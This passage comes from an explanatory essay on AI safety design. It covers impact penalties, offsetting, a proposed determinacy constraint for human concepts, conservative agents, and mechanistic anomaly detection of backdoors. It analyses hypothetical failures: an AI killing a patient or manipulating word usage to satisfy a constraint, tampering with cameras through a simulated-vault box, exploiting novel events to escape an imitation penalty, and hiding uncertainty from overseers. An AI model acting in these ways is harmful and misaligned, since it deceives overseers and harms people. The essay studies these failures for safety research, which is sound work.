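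A different approach comes from Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. They imagine an AI that doesn't yet know its true goal and has a probability *p* of learning it at each step. They prove that it does best by maximizing

*R̄*(*s*ᵢ) − (*p* / (1 − *p*)) · average over *R* of [*V*_R(*b*ᵢ) − *V*_R(*s*ᵢ)]

where *R̄* is the average of the possible rewards, *V*_R is how well the AI could do at reward *R* from a given state, and *b*ᵢ is the inaction baseline at step *i*. (If the baseline involves chance, they average over that too.)

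Nothing the AI does can change *V*_R(*b*ᵢ), so subtracting it lowers every plan's score equally. The baseline therefore doesn't affect which plan scores highest, even though this looks like an ordinary impact penalty. The AI balances its expected reward against its ability to pursue later goals. It leaves the rescued vase alone and closes the door, because in both cases a whole vase leaves it more options than a broken one.

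Without a working baseline, however, the AI again has a reason to interfere, for example by taking away someone's sandwich. Turner and colleagues also warn that an AI that values its own power may stop people from correcting it. And the formula doesn't really separate means from consequences, because the AI would still have a reason to replant the weeds.

The 2022 paper *Counterfactual harm* measures how much worse an outcome is than it would have been under a default action, and lets designers count only the harm that passes along causal paths they choose. This could help to distinguish the door example from the belt example, but the designers would have to specify the default action, the paths, and a score for every outcome.

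Newer work has mostly kept the old baselines. Overman and Bayati's changes to AUP don't directly affect offsetting. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes side-effect methods as penalizing deviations from a baseline in which the agent often takes no action. No published baseline seems to prevent bad offsetting and permit good offsetting in general.

### Three ways to make an answer definite again

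The determinacy constraint has no literature on offsetting, so the analysis from here on is constructed. An AI that has made a protected question unclear, or expects it to become unclear, could restore the original object, remove the unclear case, or change how people use the word. Whether this works depends on what the designers check:

- *Final state*: the questions must have definite answers about how things stand on a chosen last day.
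- *Whole course*: the questions must have definite answers throughout, including questions about whether something is the same as before.
- *Causal history*: the designers ask why things are as they are, instead of whether they are the same, and people hear the answers.

The table assumes that words mean whatever people mean by them at the time of the check.

| What the AI does | Final state | Whole course | Causal history |
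|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps a chair for an identical one | Allows | Allows | Allows, but people learn of it |
| Replaces the chair bit by bit | Allows | Forbids | Allows, but people learn of it |
| Kills a patient to settle whether she is alive | Allows | Allows, if she dies early enough | Allows, but people learn of it |
| Persuades everyone to use "alive" differently | Allows | Allows, if the meaning changes early enough | Allows, and people may not learn of it |

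### The replaced chair

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields. Someone asks it whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should answer "yes", even though its description of the world may contain no lasting objects. As she understands it, the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 because it is the same chair.

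Now suppose someone secretly took the chair away at 7:05 and put an identical one in its place. An impact measure that compares only the state of the room gives no penalty. The final-state check also passes, because there is clearly a chair in the room. But the statement that the chair looks the same because "nothing has happened to it" is plainly false, since somebody chose the replacement to match.

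Some impact measures that seem to track the whole episode also depend only on its final state. Naiff and Goel describe one that penalizes the AI at each step for the change in distance from the baseline, *γ* · *d*(next state) − *d*(present state). With suitable discounting, the terms cancel over an episode and leave only the final distance, multiplied by *γ*ᵀ, where *T* is the number of steps. An AI that swapped the chair and matched the room exactly would receive no total penalty.

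Checking the whole course of events has the odd result that the constraint can allow a fast replacement but forbid a slow one. After somebody swaps the chair for another, "Is it the same chair?" has a definite answer, "no", so the course of events stays inside *D* and the constraint allows it. If somebody instead replaces the chair one splinter at a time, the question may have no definite answer, and then the constraint forbids the replacement. It would also forbid ordinary repairs to the ship of Theseus, the philosophical example of a ship whose owners replace its planks until none of the originals is left.

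Questions about causes avoid this problem. The ship looks much as it did years ago because the people repairing it chose similar planks, and that explanation is true whether or not we call it the same ship. The ordinary explanation for the chair, that it simply stayed where it was, is false whether the replacement was fast or slow. Christiano and colleagues would also accept "chance" as an answer here, as long as the AI doesn't claim that the ordinary explanation is true.

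The same test applies to people. Suppose an AI scans a woman at noon, destroying her body, runs her as a program until six, and then builds a perfect copy of her body. A check at six would find her clearly alive on all three of the earlier sharpenings, but a check of the whole afternoon would find six hours when it was unclear whether she was alive. If the AI instead prepares the copy beforehand and makes the exchange in an instant, there is no unclear period. Asking why the woman at home looks like the one who was there that morning would still reveal the exchange.

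### Removing the unclear case

We may also want an AI to restore a person. Suppose an AI has cooled a patient for an operation until her heart and brain stopped. Like the volunteers in the freezers, she now has a determinacy score *V* of 0.33. The AI could revive her, leave her cold, or let her die.

The relative version penalizes lost determinacy, here by 0.67 per hour. We follow the patient for 24 hours and assume that the AI revives her or lets her die at the start of the second hour.

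| After the first hour | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her cold | 16 | 0.67 |
| Revive her | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Let her die | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With the inaction baseline, the AI has a strong reason to end her unclear condition, but no reason to prefer reviving her. If reviving her is difficult and letting her die is easy, the rest of its reward may favour her death. The stepwise baseline removes the pressure both to let her die and to revive her.

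This problem is worse than the one with the vase, where the inaction baseline at least gave the right behaviour at the door. Here, the AI can cancel the loss in a good or a bad way in the same situation, and no choice of baseline can separate the two, because the score does not depend on which answer the question has.

If the absolute version applies only to the final day, it does no better, because the AI can satisfy it either by reviving the patient or by letting her die. If it applies to the whole period, killing her after she has been cooled doesn't help the AI satisfy it, because her condition has already been unclear. But the AI can act earlier. Suppose a healthy woman has a 2% chance of a stroke this year that would leave her condition unclear, and the constraint permits a risk of 1%. An AI that can't prevent the stroke could meet the limit by killing her first, quickly enough that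 her condition is never in doubt.

Asking about causes gives people the information they need to object to the plan. The question "Did she die because of something the AI did?" has a definite answer, "yes", so the plan fails only if somebody rejects it.

### Changing the word

Reviving a hundred cooled patients takes a hundred difficult operations, but an AI could settle all the cases at once by changing what people mean by "alive". If everyone came to judge life by memories and character alone, the patients would be clearly alive, and the relative penalty would fall from 67 to zero. It would also fall to zero if everyone decided that cold patients were dead, but a hospital might then stop paying for the freezers, which could kill the patients.

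Not every such change is manipulation. The Harvard committee's definition of death settled many cases, and doctors and lawyers argued for it openly. To distinguish a change like that from a campaign by the AI, we'd want to ask why people's usage changed. But asking about causes helps much less here than it does with the chair. As with the machines in Bob's neurons, a reporter could attribute the change to chance, even if the AI had caused it with thousands of well-chosen remarks.

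The AI gains nothing from the campaign if the designers fix the meanings at an earlier date. If they want meanings to develop, they can adapt a method from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). The paper calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want from it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it, and gives a person's political beliefs as a possible example. The method scores each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action, while everything else responds to what the AI really does.

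Applying this method to "alive" means judging every plan by the usage that would have followed from the default. If people would have remained divided about the cold patients, each patient's score stays at 0.33 however successful the AI's campaign is. The method only removes the reward for controlling usage, whereas an impact penalty also pushes the AI to keep usage constant.

The AI could still change usage by accident, for instance by writing most of what people read. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that the delicate part be *stable*, meaning that unintended influences are unlikely to do harm, and they consider proving this an open problem. The method also needs a default action. For effects that take more than one step, experiments alone can't show what would have happened, so the AI would need a causal model of how people come to use words.

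### Which answer do we want?

The most direct way to protect the cooled patient is to score the answer itself. If we replace |2*p* − 1| with *p*, the share of sharpenings on which she is alive, she scores 1 when clearly alive, 0.33 when cold, and 0 when dead. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty over the 24 hours is still 0.67 for reviving her and 16 for leaving her cold, but the penalty for letting her die becomes 23.67, from 0.67 for the first hour and 1 for each of the other 23.

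This is no longer a constraint on determinacy alone, because the designers have decided that "yes" is the better answer. They'd have to make the same decision for every question on the list, and for "Is she in pain?" the better answer is "no". Even for "Is she alive?", "yes" isn't always better. If a dying patient has asked her doctors not to put her on a ventilator, this score gives the AI a reason to do it anyway, because a beating heart scores 0.33 and death scores 0. Someone who knows her wishes has to judge which answer is better in her case.

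## What tested methods resemble a determinacy constraint, and can they be combined with impact penalties?

Nobody seems to have built or tested a planner that has to keep human questions determinate. Researchers have studied several related methods that make an AI cautious about unfamiliar situations or situations where its own concepts stop working. The method closest in aim to the constraint is only a proposal.

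### When the usual connotations come apart

*By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, an online post from 2019, considers a race of beings created to enjoy being slaves. We object to slavery partly because slaves are unwilling, so it's hard to know what we should want for these beings. There is no point in freeing them, and forcibly changing what they enjoy conflicts with other things we value. The post suggests avoiding such situations by automatically penalizing any in which the ideas that normally go with a strong preference no longer occur together. By this rule, robots that feel nothing are better than willing slaves, and vat-grown meat is better than an animal bred to want to be eaten.

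Other considerations can outweigh the penalty. For example, the usual connotations of sexuality no longer always occur together, and people may decide on reflection that they don't mind. The determinacy constraint has no such exception. It also covers different cases, because "Is he a slave?" and "Is he willing?" can both have a clear "yes" even when people have no settled view of whether willing slavery is bad.

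A commenter thought that the rule followed from something more basic. A planner picks the plan it rates highest, so it tends to pick plans it has overrated. If it rates 1,000 strange plans that are all worth nothing, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 32 points on average. A planner that allowed for the uncertainty in its ratings would mark such plans down without a special rule for strange situations. Four years later, the post's author agreed. But this argument is about uncertain ratings, and a planner can be quite certain how people would rate something that has no clear description.

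### Splintered concepts

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, call it *model splintering* when conditions change so much that definitions stop working. Suppose we reward a robot for collecting red cubes in a room where every red object is a cube and every cube is red. If it then moves to a room with red balls and blue cubes, it could extend its goal to red things or to cubes.

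In one formal account, each model of the world has a set of features, a range of environments in which it is valid, and a probability for each prediction. Newton's mechanics, for example, is valid only at speeds far below that of light. When the AI adopts a better model with more features or a wider range, its reward splinters if the reward has several natural extensions that agree on the old cases but not on the new ones.

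This is very close to our definition of an indeterminate question, with extensions in place of admissible sharpenings. However, which sharpenings are admissible depends on how people use the word, whereas what the AI has seen determines which extensions count. The robot may be unsure whether we wanted red things or cubes even though we know, and then we can tell it. If people themselves have no settled view, asking them won't reveal one.

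Designers could also forbid plans that leave the range in which the AI's model is valid. This would help keep its predictions reliable, but human concepts could still become indeterminate. For example, a model may be completely reliable about a hundred flasks of carbon atoms even though there is no answer to whether the diamond is in the room.

*Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept safely after it has splintered. Armstrong and colleagues tested an algorithm for this, called ACE, on a video game in which the player dodges monsters and lava to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and an ordinary agent learned to go right. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent often ran past it and kept jumping against the far wall.

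The ACE agent looked at 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and came up with two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. It could then show a person one image for each goal and ask which was correct. After practising on the chosen goal, it played 50,000 new levels. A more cautious version pursued the average of both goals without asking anyone.

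| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always heads right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

ACE clearly improved on ordinary training, though it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is proprietary and the test used only one simple game, so it's hard to say how far the result extends. ACE also works out which clear concept, such as a coin, people had in mind, whereas a determinacy constraint has to recognize when no choice between the candidate concepts would be correct.

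Even noticing that something has changed is difficult. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes tests on the same game in which an agent could hand over control to an expert for the rest of a level. Two established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those methods usually have to detect. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so it was more likely to ask when a level lasted longer. Plaut notes that this works only because heading for the wrong place does no harm in the game.

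### The pessimistic agent

The strongest theorem about avoiding the unfamiliar is in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent weights many models of how the world might work by how well each fits the evidence. It takes the highest-weighted models until their combined weight exceeds a share *β* of the total, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models.

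Suppose one model has a weight of 0.90 and predicts a value of 0.9 for scanning a patient. A second has a weight of 0.09 and predicts 0. Both predict 0.5 for ordinary treatment. An agent that averages over its models will scan the patient, and so will a pessimistic agent with *β* = 0.85, because it considers only the first model. With *β* = 0.95, the pessimistic agent must also consider the second model, so it chooses ordinary treatment.

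The agent can also let a mentor, such as a person, choose an action. It does so when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls towards zero.

Their safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened. For the true model of the world, imagine a twin that is identical until *E* occurs and then gives no reward ever again. As long as *E* hasn't occurred, no evidence can distinguish the two. If *β* is high enough, the twin stays among the models that the agent considers, so causing *E* has a worst case of zero and the agent avoids it. The exact result is

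*P*(the agent never causes *E* for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − *β*) / (*c*_E · *w*)

where *w* is the true model's initial weight and *c*_E is the twin's weight divided by the true model's. With *w* = 0.01 and *c*_E = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires *β* to be at least 0.9999999.

This is useful here because the designers don't have to describe *E*. *E* could be "somebody enters a condition in which it is unclear whether she is alive", and the agent would avoid causing it without a list of sharpenings. Nobody has to write a program that can recognize *E* from the agent's record of actions and observations, but such a program must exist. If "alive" has open texture, it isn't obvious that one does.

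Hospitals also already have patients whose brains have stopped while their hearts beat, and the theorem doesn't rule out an agent with such a case in its record causing another. We could choose a narrower event, such as the first time somebody survives only as a program. But if the agent gives less weight to more complicated models, a complicated event has a small *c*_E and needs a very high *β*. The agent would then also avoid every simpler event that has never happened, including many harmless ones. It might let its mentor open the first bridge of a new kind. Once the mentor has done so and the rewards continue, the agent has evidence against the twin and can open the next. Likewise, if the mentor scanned one patient and the rewards continued, the agent could scan the next.

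Cohen and Hutter's agent also can't be run except with very simple sets of models, but they hope approximations will keep some of the guarantee.

In a later paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that simple unprecedented events keep occurring however long an agent runs. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions after training on enormous datasets. This suggests that an AI that avoids novelty will keep raising false alarms even after long experience.

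Their main result concerns a common safeguard that penalizes an agent for acting differently from a model of how trusted people act. A careful model gives some probability to people behaving differently after something entirely new happens, so the penalty for the agent behaving differently then is small. The agent can wait for such an event and then pursue its reward almost freely. The proof also uses a twin, this time a copy of the model of people that switches to pursuing reward once the event has occurred. Uncertainty about what follows a new event makes the pessimistic agent careful, but here it keeps the penalty for bad behaviour small. Cohen and colleagues found signs of the effect in a language model, with bad though not catastrophic results. They recommend copying people with a method that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet run that method exactly either.

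### Distance from what people understand

A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's announcement proposed penalizing situations that are far from any that people understand. The AI and a person each have a model of the world that predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. A state in the AI's model is close to a state in the person's model if no sequence of actions would lead the two models to very different predictions. The AI estimates how good a state is by averaging the person's ratings of nearby states, and it penalizes or flags a state that isn't near any state in the person's model.

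The flasks would probably get a penalty, because asking for the diamond leads to an unusual hour of assembly. But someone replied with a case in which the penalty fails completely. In this case, the AI connects the cameras and controls to a box that runs the person's own model of a normal vault and shows whatever that model predicts. Every action then produces the footage the person would expect, so the distance is zero even if the diamond is gone.

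The commenter replied that if the AI's model makes identical predictions for the two states, it contains no knowledge of the difference for a reporter to find. The commenter added that the AI has no reason to seek out the box, since a real vault and a simulated one get the same rating, and that something in the real world might break the box, which would make the simulated vault harder to predict.

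The person who had raised the problem replied that the AI knew about the box when it planned to build it. As tasks get harder, protecting a real diamond gets harder too, while building the box stays about as hard, so the AI does acquire a reason to prefer the box. People might still notice something odd in the steps leading up to it, but an AI could start from many ordinary-looking states and tamper in ways that nobody understands.

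### The same result for a different reason

Another line of work, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, looks for oddities inside the AI instead of in the world. It tries to flag outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons", in the words of *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. The predictor in the SmartVault might forecast that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there, or because a screen in front of the camera shows one. The two forecasts look the same, but the computations behind them should differ. Checking which computation produced the forecast resembles asking why the chair looks the same as it did a minute ago.

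The research group EleutherAI tested the idea on language models it had trained to answer questions in two ways. When a prompt began with "Alice:", the model answered as accurately as it could, and when it began with "Bob:", the model used a fixed rule that gave the right answer only some of the time. A simple detector, given no labels, scored how suspicious each case was from the model's internal activity. On average, it ranked a random Bob case as more suspicious than a random Alice case about 95% of the time.

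In a later, less encouraging update, EleutherAI reported that switching from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B made detection much worse on everything except arithmetic. The internal activity for Alice and Bob was less distinct in Llama, although Llama still behaved in both ways. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) then tried a large variety of detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They think the technique might already be useful where little is at stake.

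Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had better results with a method that starts from a trusted set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally. To estimate whether the model handles a new input with the same internal machinery as the trusted examples, they measure how far both depend on the same parameters. They tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. Across seven kinds of attack and four image datasets, their method averaged 0.93 on a measure of defence effectiveness, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also worked on several kinds of backdoor in language models, including models altered to hide them.

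In all these tests, the researchers had planted the odd behaviour themselves, so every case had a definite answer. That suits the search for a swapped diamond, but a detector of unusual computation might miss cases that matter to the determinacy constraint and flag others that don't. A predictor can use ordinary medical knowledge to forecast that a patient will end up on a ventilator with a brain that has stopped, and it's still unclear whether she is alive. Conversely, a predictor might need rarely used mechanisms to forecast how a new alloy behaves in a bridge, even though the structure is clearly still a bridge.

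### A score for novelty

The weakness that most of these methods share is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a planner has a million past cases on record and gives each predicted result a novelty score, which is the number of times we'd have to halve the whole record to reach the share of cases that resemble it:

*N* = log₂(1 / share of similar cases)

The table compares this with the determinacy score *V* for "Is she alive?", using the same three sharpenings as before. The shares are invented.

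| Predicted result | Share of similar cases | Novelty *N* | Determinacy *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient sleeps in a hospital bed | 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A patient is on a ventilator, and her brain has stopped | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.33 |
| A woman walks over a bridge made of a new material | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 |
| A woman survives only as a program | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.33 |

A planner that rejects everything above 15 would reject the bridge and accept the ventilator. Lowering the limit to 5 would make it reject both. The determinacy constraint accepts the bridge and rejects the ventilator because the bridge has a clearer answer. No limit on novelty can do the same, because the bridge is more novel than the ventilator.

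The two scores also change differently over time. If somebody scans a thousand people, the novelty of the last row falls to about 10, the same as the ventilator's. The row's determinacy stays at 0.33 until people change how they use the word "alive". So a novelty penalty protects people best against the first case of something, and gradually stops protecting them if more cases follow.

Novelty can still be useful as a warning. The designers' list of sharpenings is most likely to be incomplete in situations that nobody has considered. They could look for gaps where the novelty score is high, but a low score would not show that the list was complete.

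### Filtering first and penalizing afterward

The simplest way to combine the two constraints is to use determinacy to filter plans and an impact measure to help rank the remaining ones. No one seems to have tested this, so we construct it here. The planner discards every plan that fails the determinacy test and scores each remaining plan by its task reward minus an AUP penalty. People then question the reporter about the few plans with the highest scores.

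People come last because they can't rely on the reporter's answers about unclear cases. The impact penalty gives some protection when people ask the wrong questions.

This combination stops much more than either constraint alone. Of the six plans compared earlier, from clearing a forest to gathering resources, it forbids or heavily penalizes all but the mirror-image dog. It also has the drawbacks of both constraints. The 1952 hospital would lose its ventilators because of the filter, and an AI defending people's factories against a rival would incur the impact penalty.

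The filter and the penalty can also conflict. If the baseline leads out of *D*, the filter rules out doing nothing, even though that option has the lowest penalty. Designers could use the relative version as the filter and accept its drawbacks, or have the AI stop and consult a person whenever doing nothing fails the test.

Another option is to rank the objectives. Aran Nayebi's 2025 work on corrigible agents (agents that accept correction) ranks several objectives, including a form of AUP. Designers could put determinacy above AUP in such a ranking, so that no reduction in impact would justify losing an answer. They would still need a limit like *ε*, because an AI that minimized its chance of leaving *D* before considering anything else would prefer a plan with a 1.00% chance to one with a 1.01% chance, even if the first plan drained a sea.

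### Asking when the penalty is high

Designers could also have an AI with an impact penalty pause and ask a person whenever the penalty for its next action passes a limit. The hospital's AI would then ask about a useful action with a large impact, instead of ruling it out as a fixed *λ* would. Lindner and colleagues mention a similar method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, which asks a person which features of the environment an AI may change and chooses the most informative questions.

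Whether this is practical depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions a day, one action in 10,000 is seriously harmful, and the alarm catches 90% of those but goes off for 2% of all actions. People would answer 20 questions a day, and about one question in 222 would involve a harmful action. They might well stop reading carefully before they reached one.

The AI also needs something safe to do while it waits. Plaut suggests doing nothing or following a fallback policy, but this raises the earlier problem that inaction can be dangerous, as when an AI is driving a car. Plaut also acknowledges that a misaligned agent might hide its uncertainty to avoid asking. The method is meant for use in training, to produce an agent that is unsure of its goal and so has a reason to ask.

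Asking several people could help separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the AI tells ten people what a plan would do to a patient and asks each whether she would be alive. If they all agree, the AI was probably just unsure what people mean. If six say "yes" and four say "no", *V* is about 0.2, using the share of people in place of the share of sharpenings, and the planner should treat the case as unclear. This experiment would be fairly cheap to run with today's models and a set of medical cases.

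However, ten people is a small sample. If one person in ten would disagree with the rest, a group of ten will still be unanimous about 35% of the time. People may also disagree because some misunderstood the facts, or agree because the AI described the case misleadingly, so the test still needs an honest reporter.

### What both would miss

The combined design misses the case of the mirror-image dog, as each constraint did alone, and it would also miss many harms to a single person or animal. An independent helper that gathers mines and factories is more worrying, because it can escape both the filter and the AUP penalty. Some ways of building the helper would incur a penalty, but a capable AI could look for one that doesn't.

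Slow persuasion, like the paperclip advertisement, can escape as well if the auxiliary goals don't involve the listener's cooperation.

Both constraints also rely on the same predictor, so they can miss the same harmful plans. If the predictor fails to predict a leak of poison gas, it will forecast that everyone is alive and that little has changed, and the plan will pass both tests. So if each constraint misses one harmful plan in ten, the two together will probably miss more than the one in a hundred expected if their misses were independent. An outside check on the predictor, such as an alarm for unusual computations, might catch some of these cases, but not a leak that the predictor missed while working normally.
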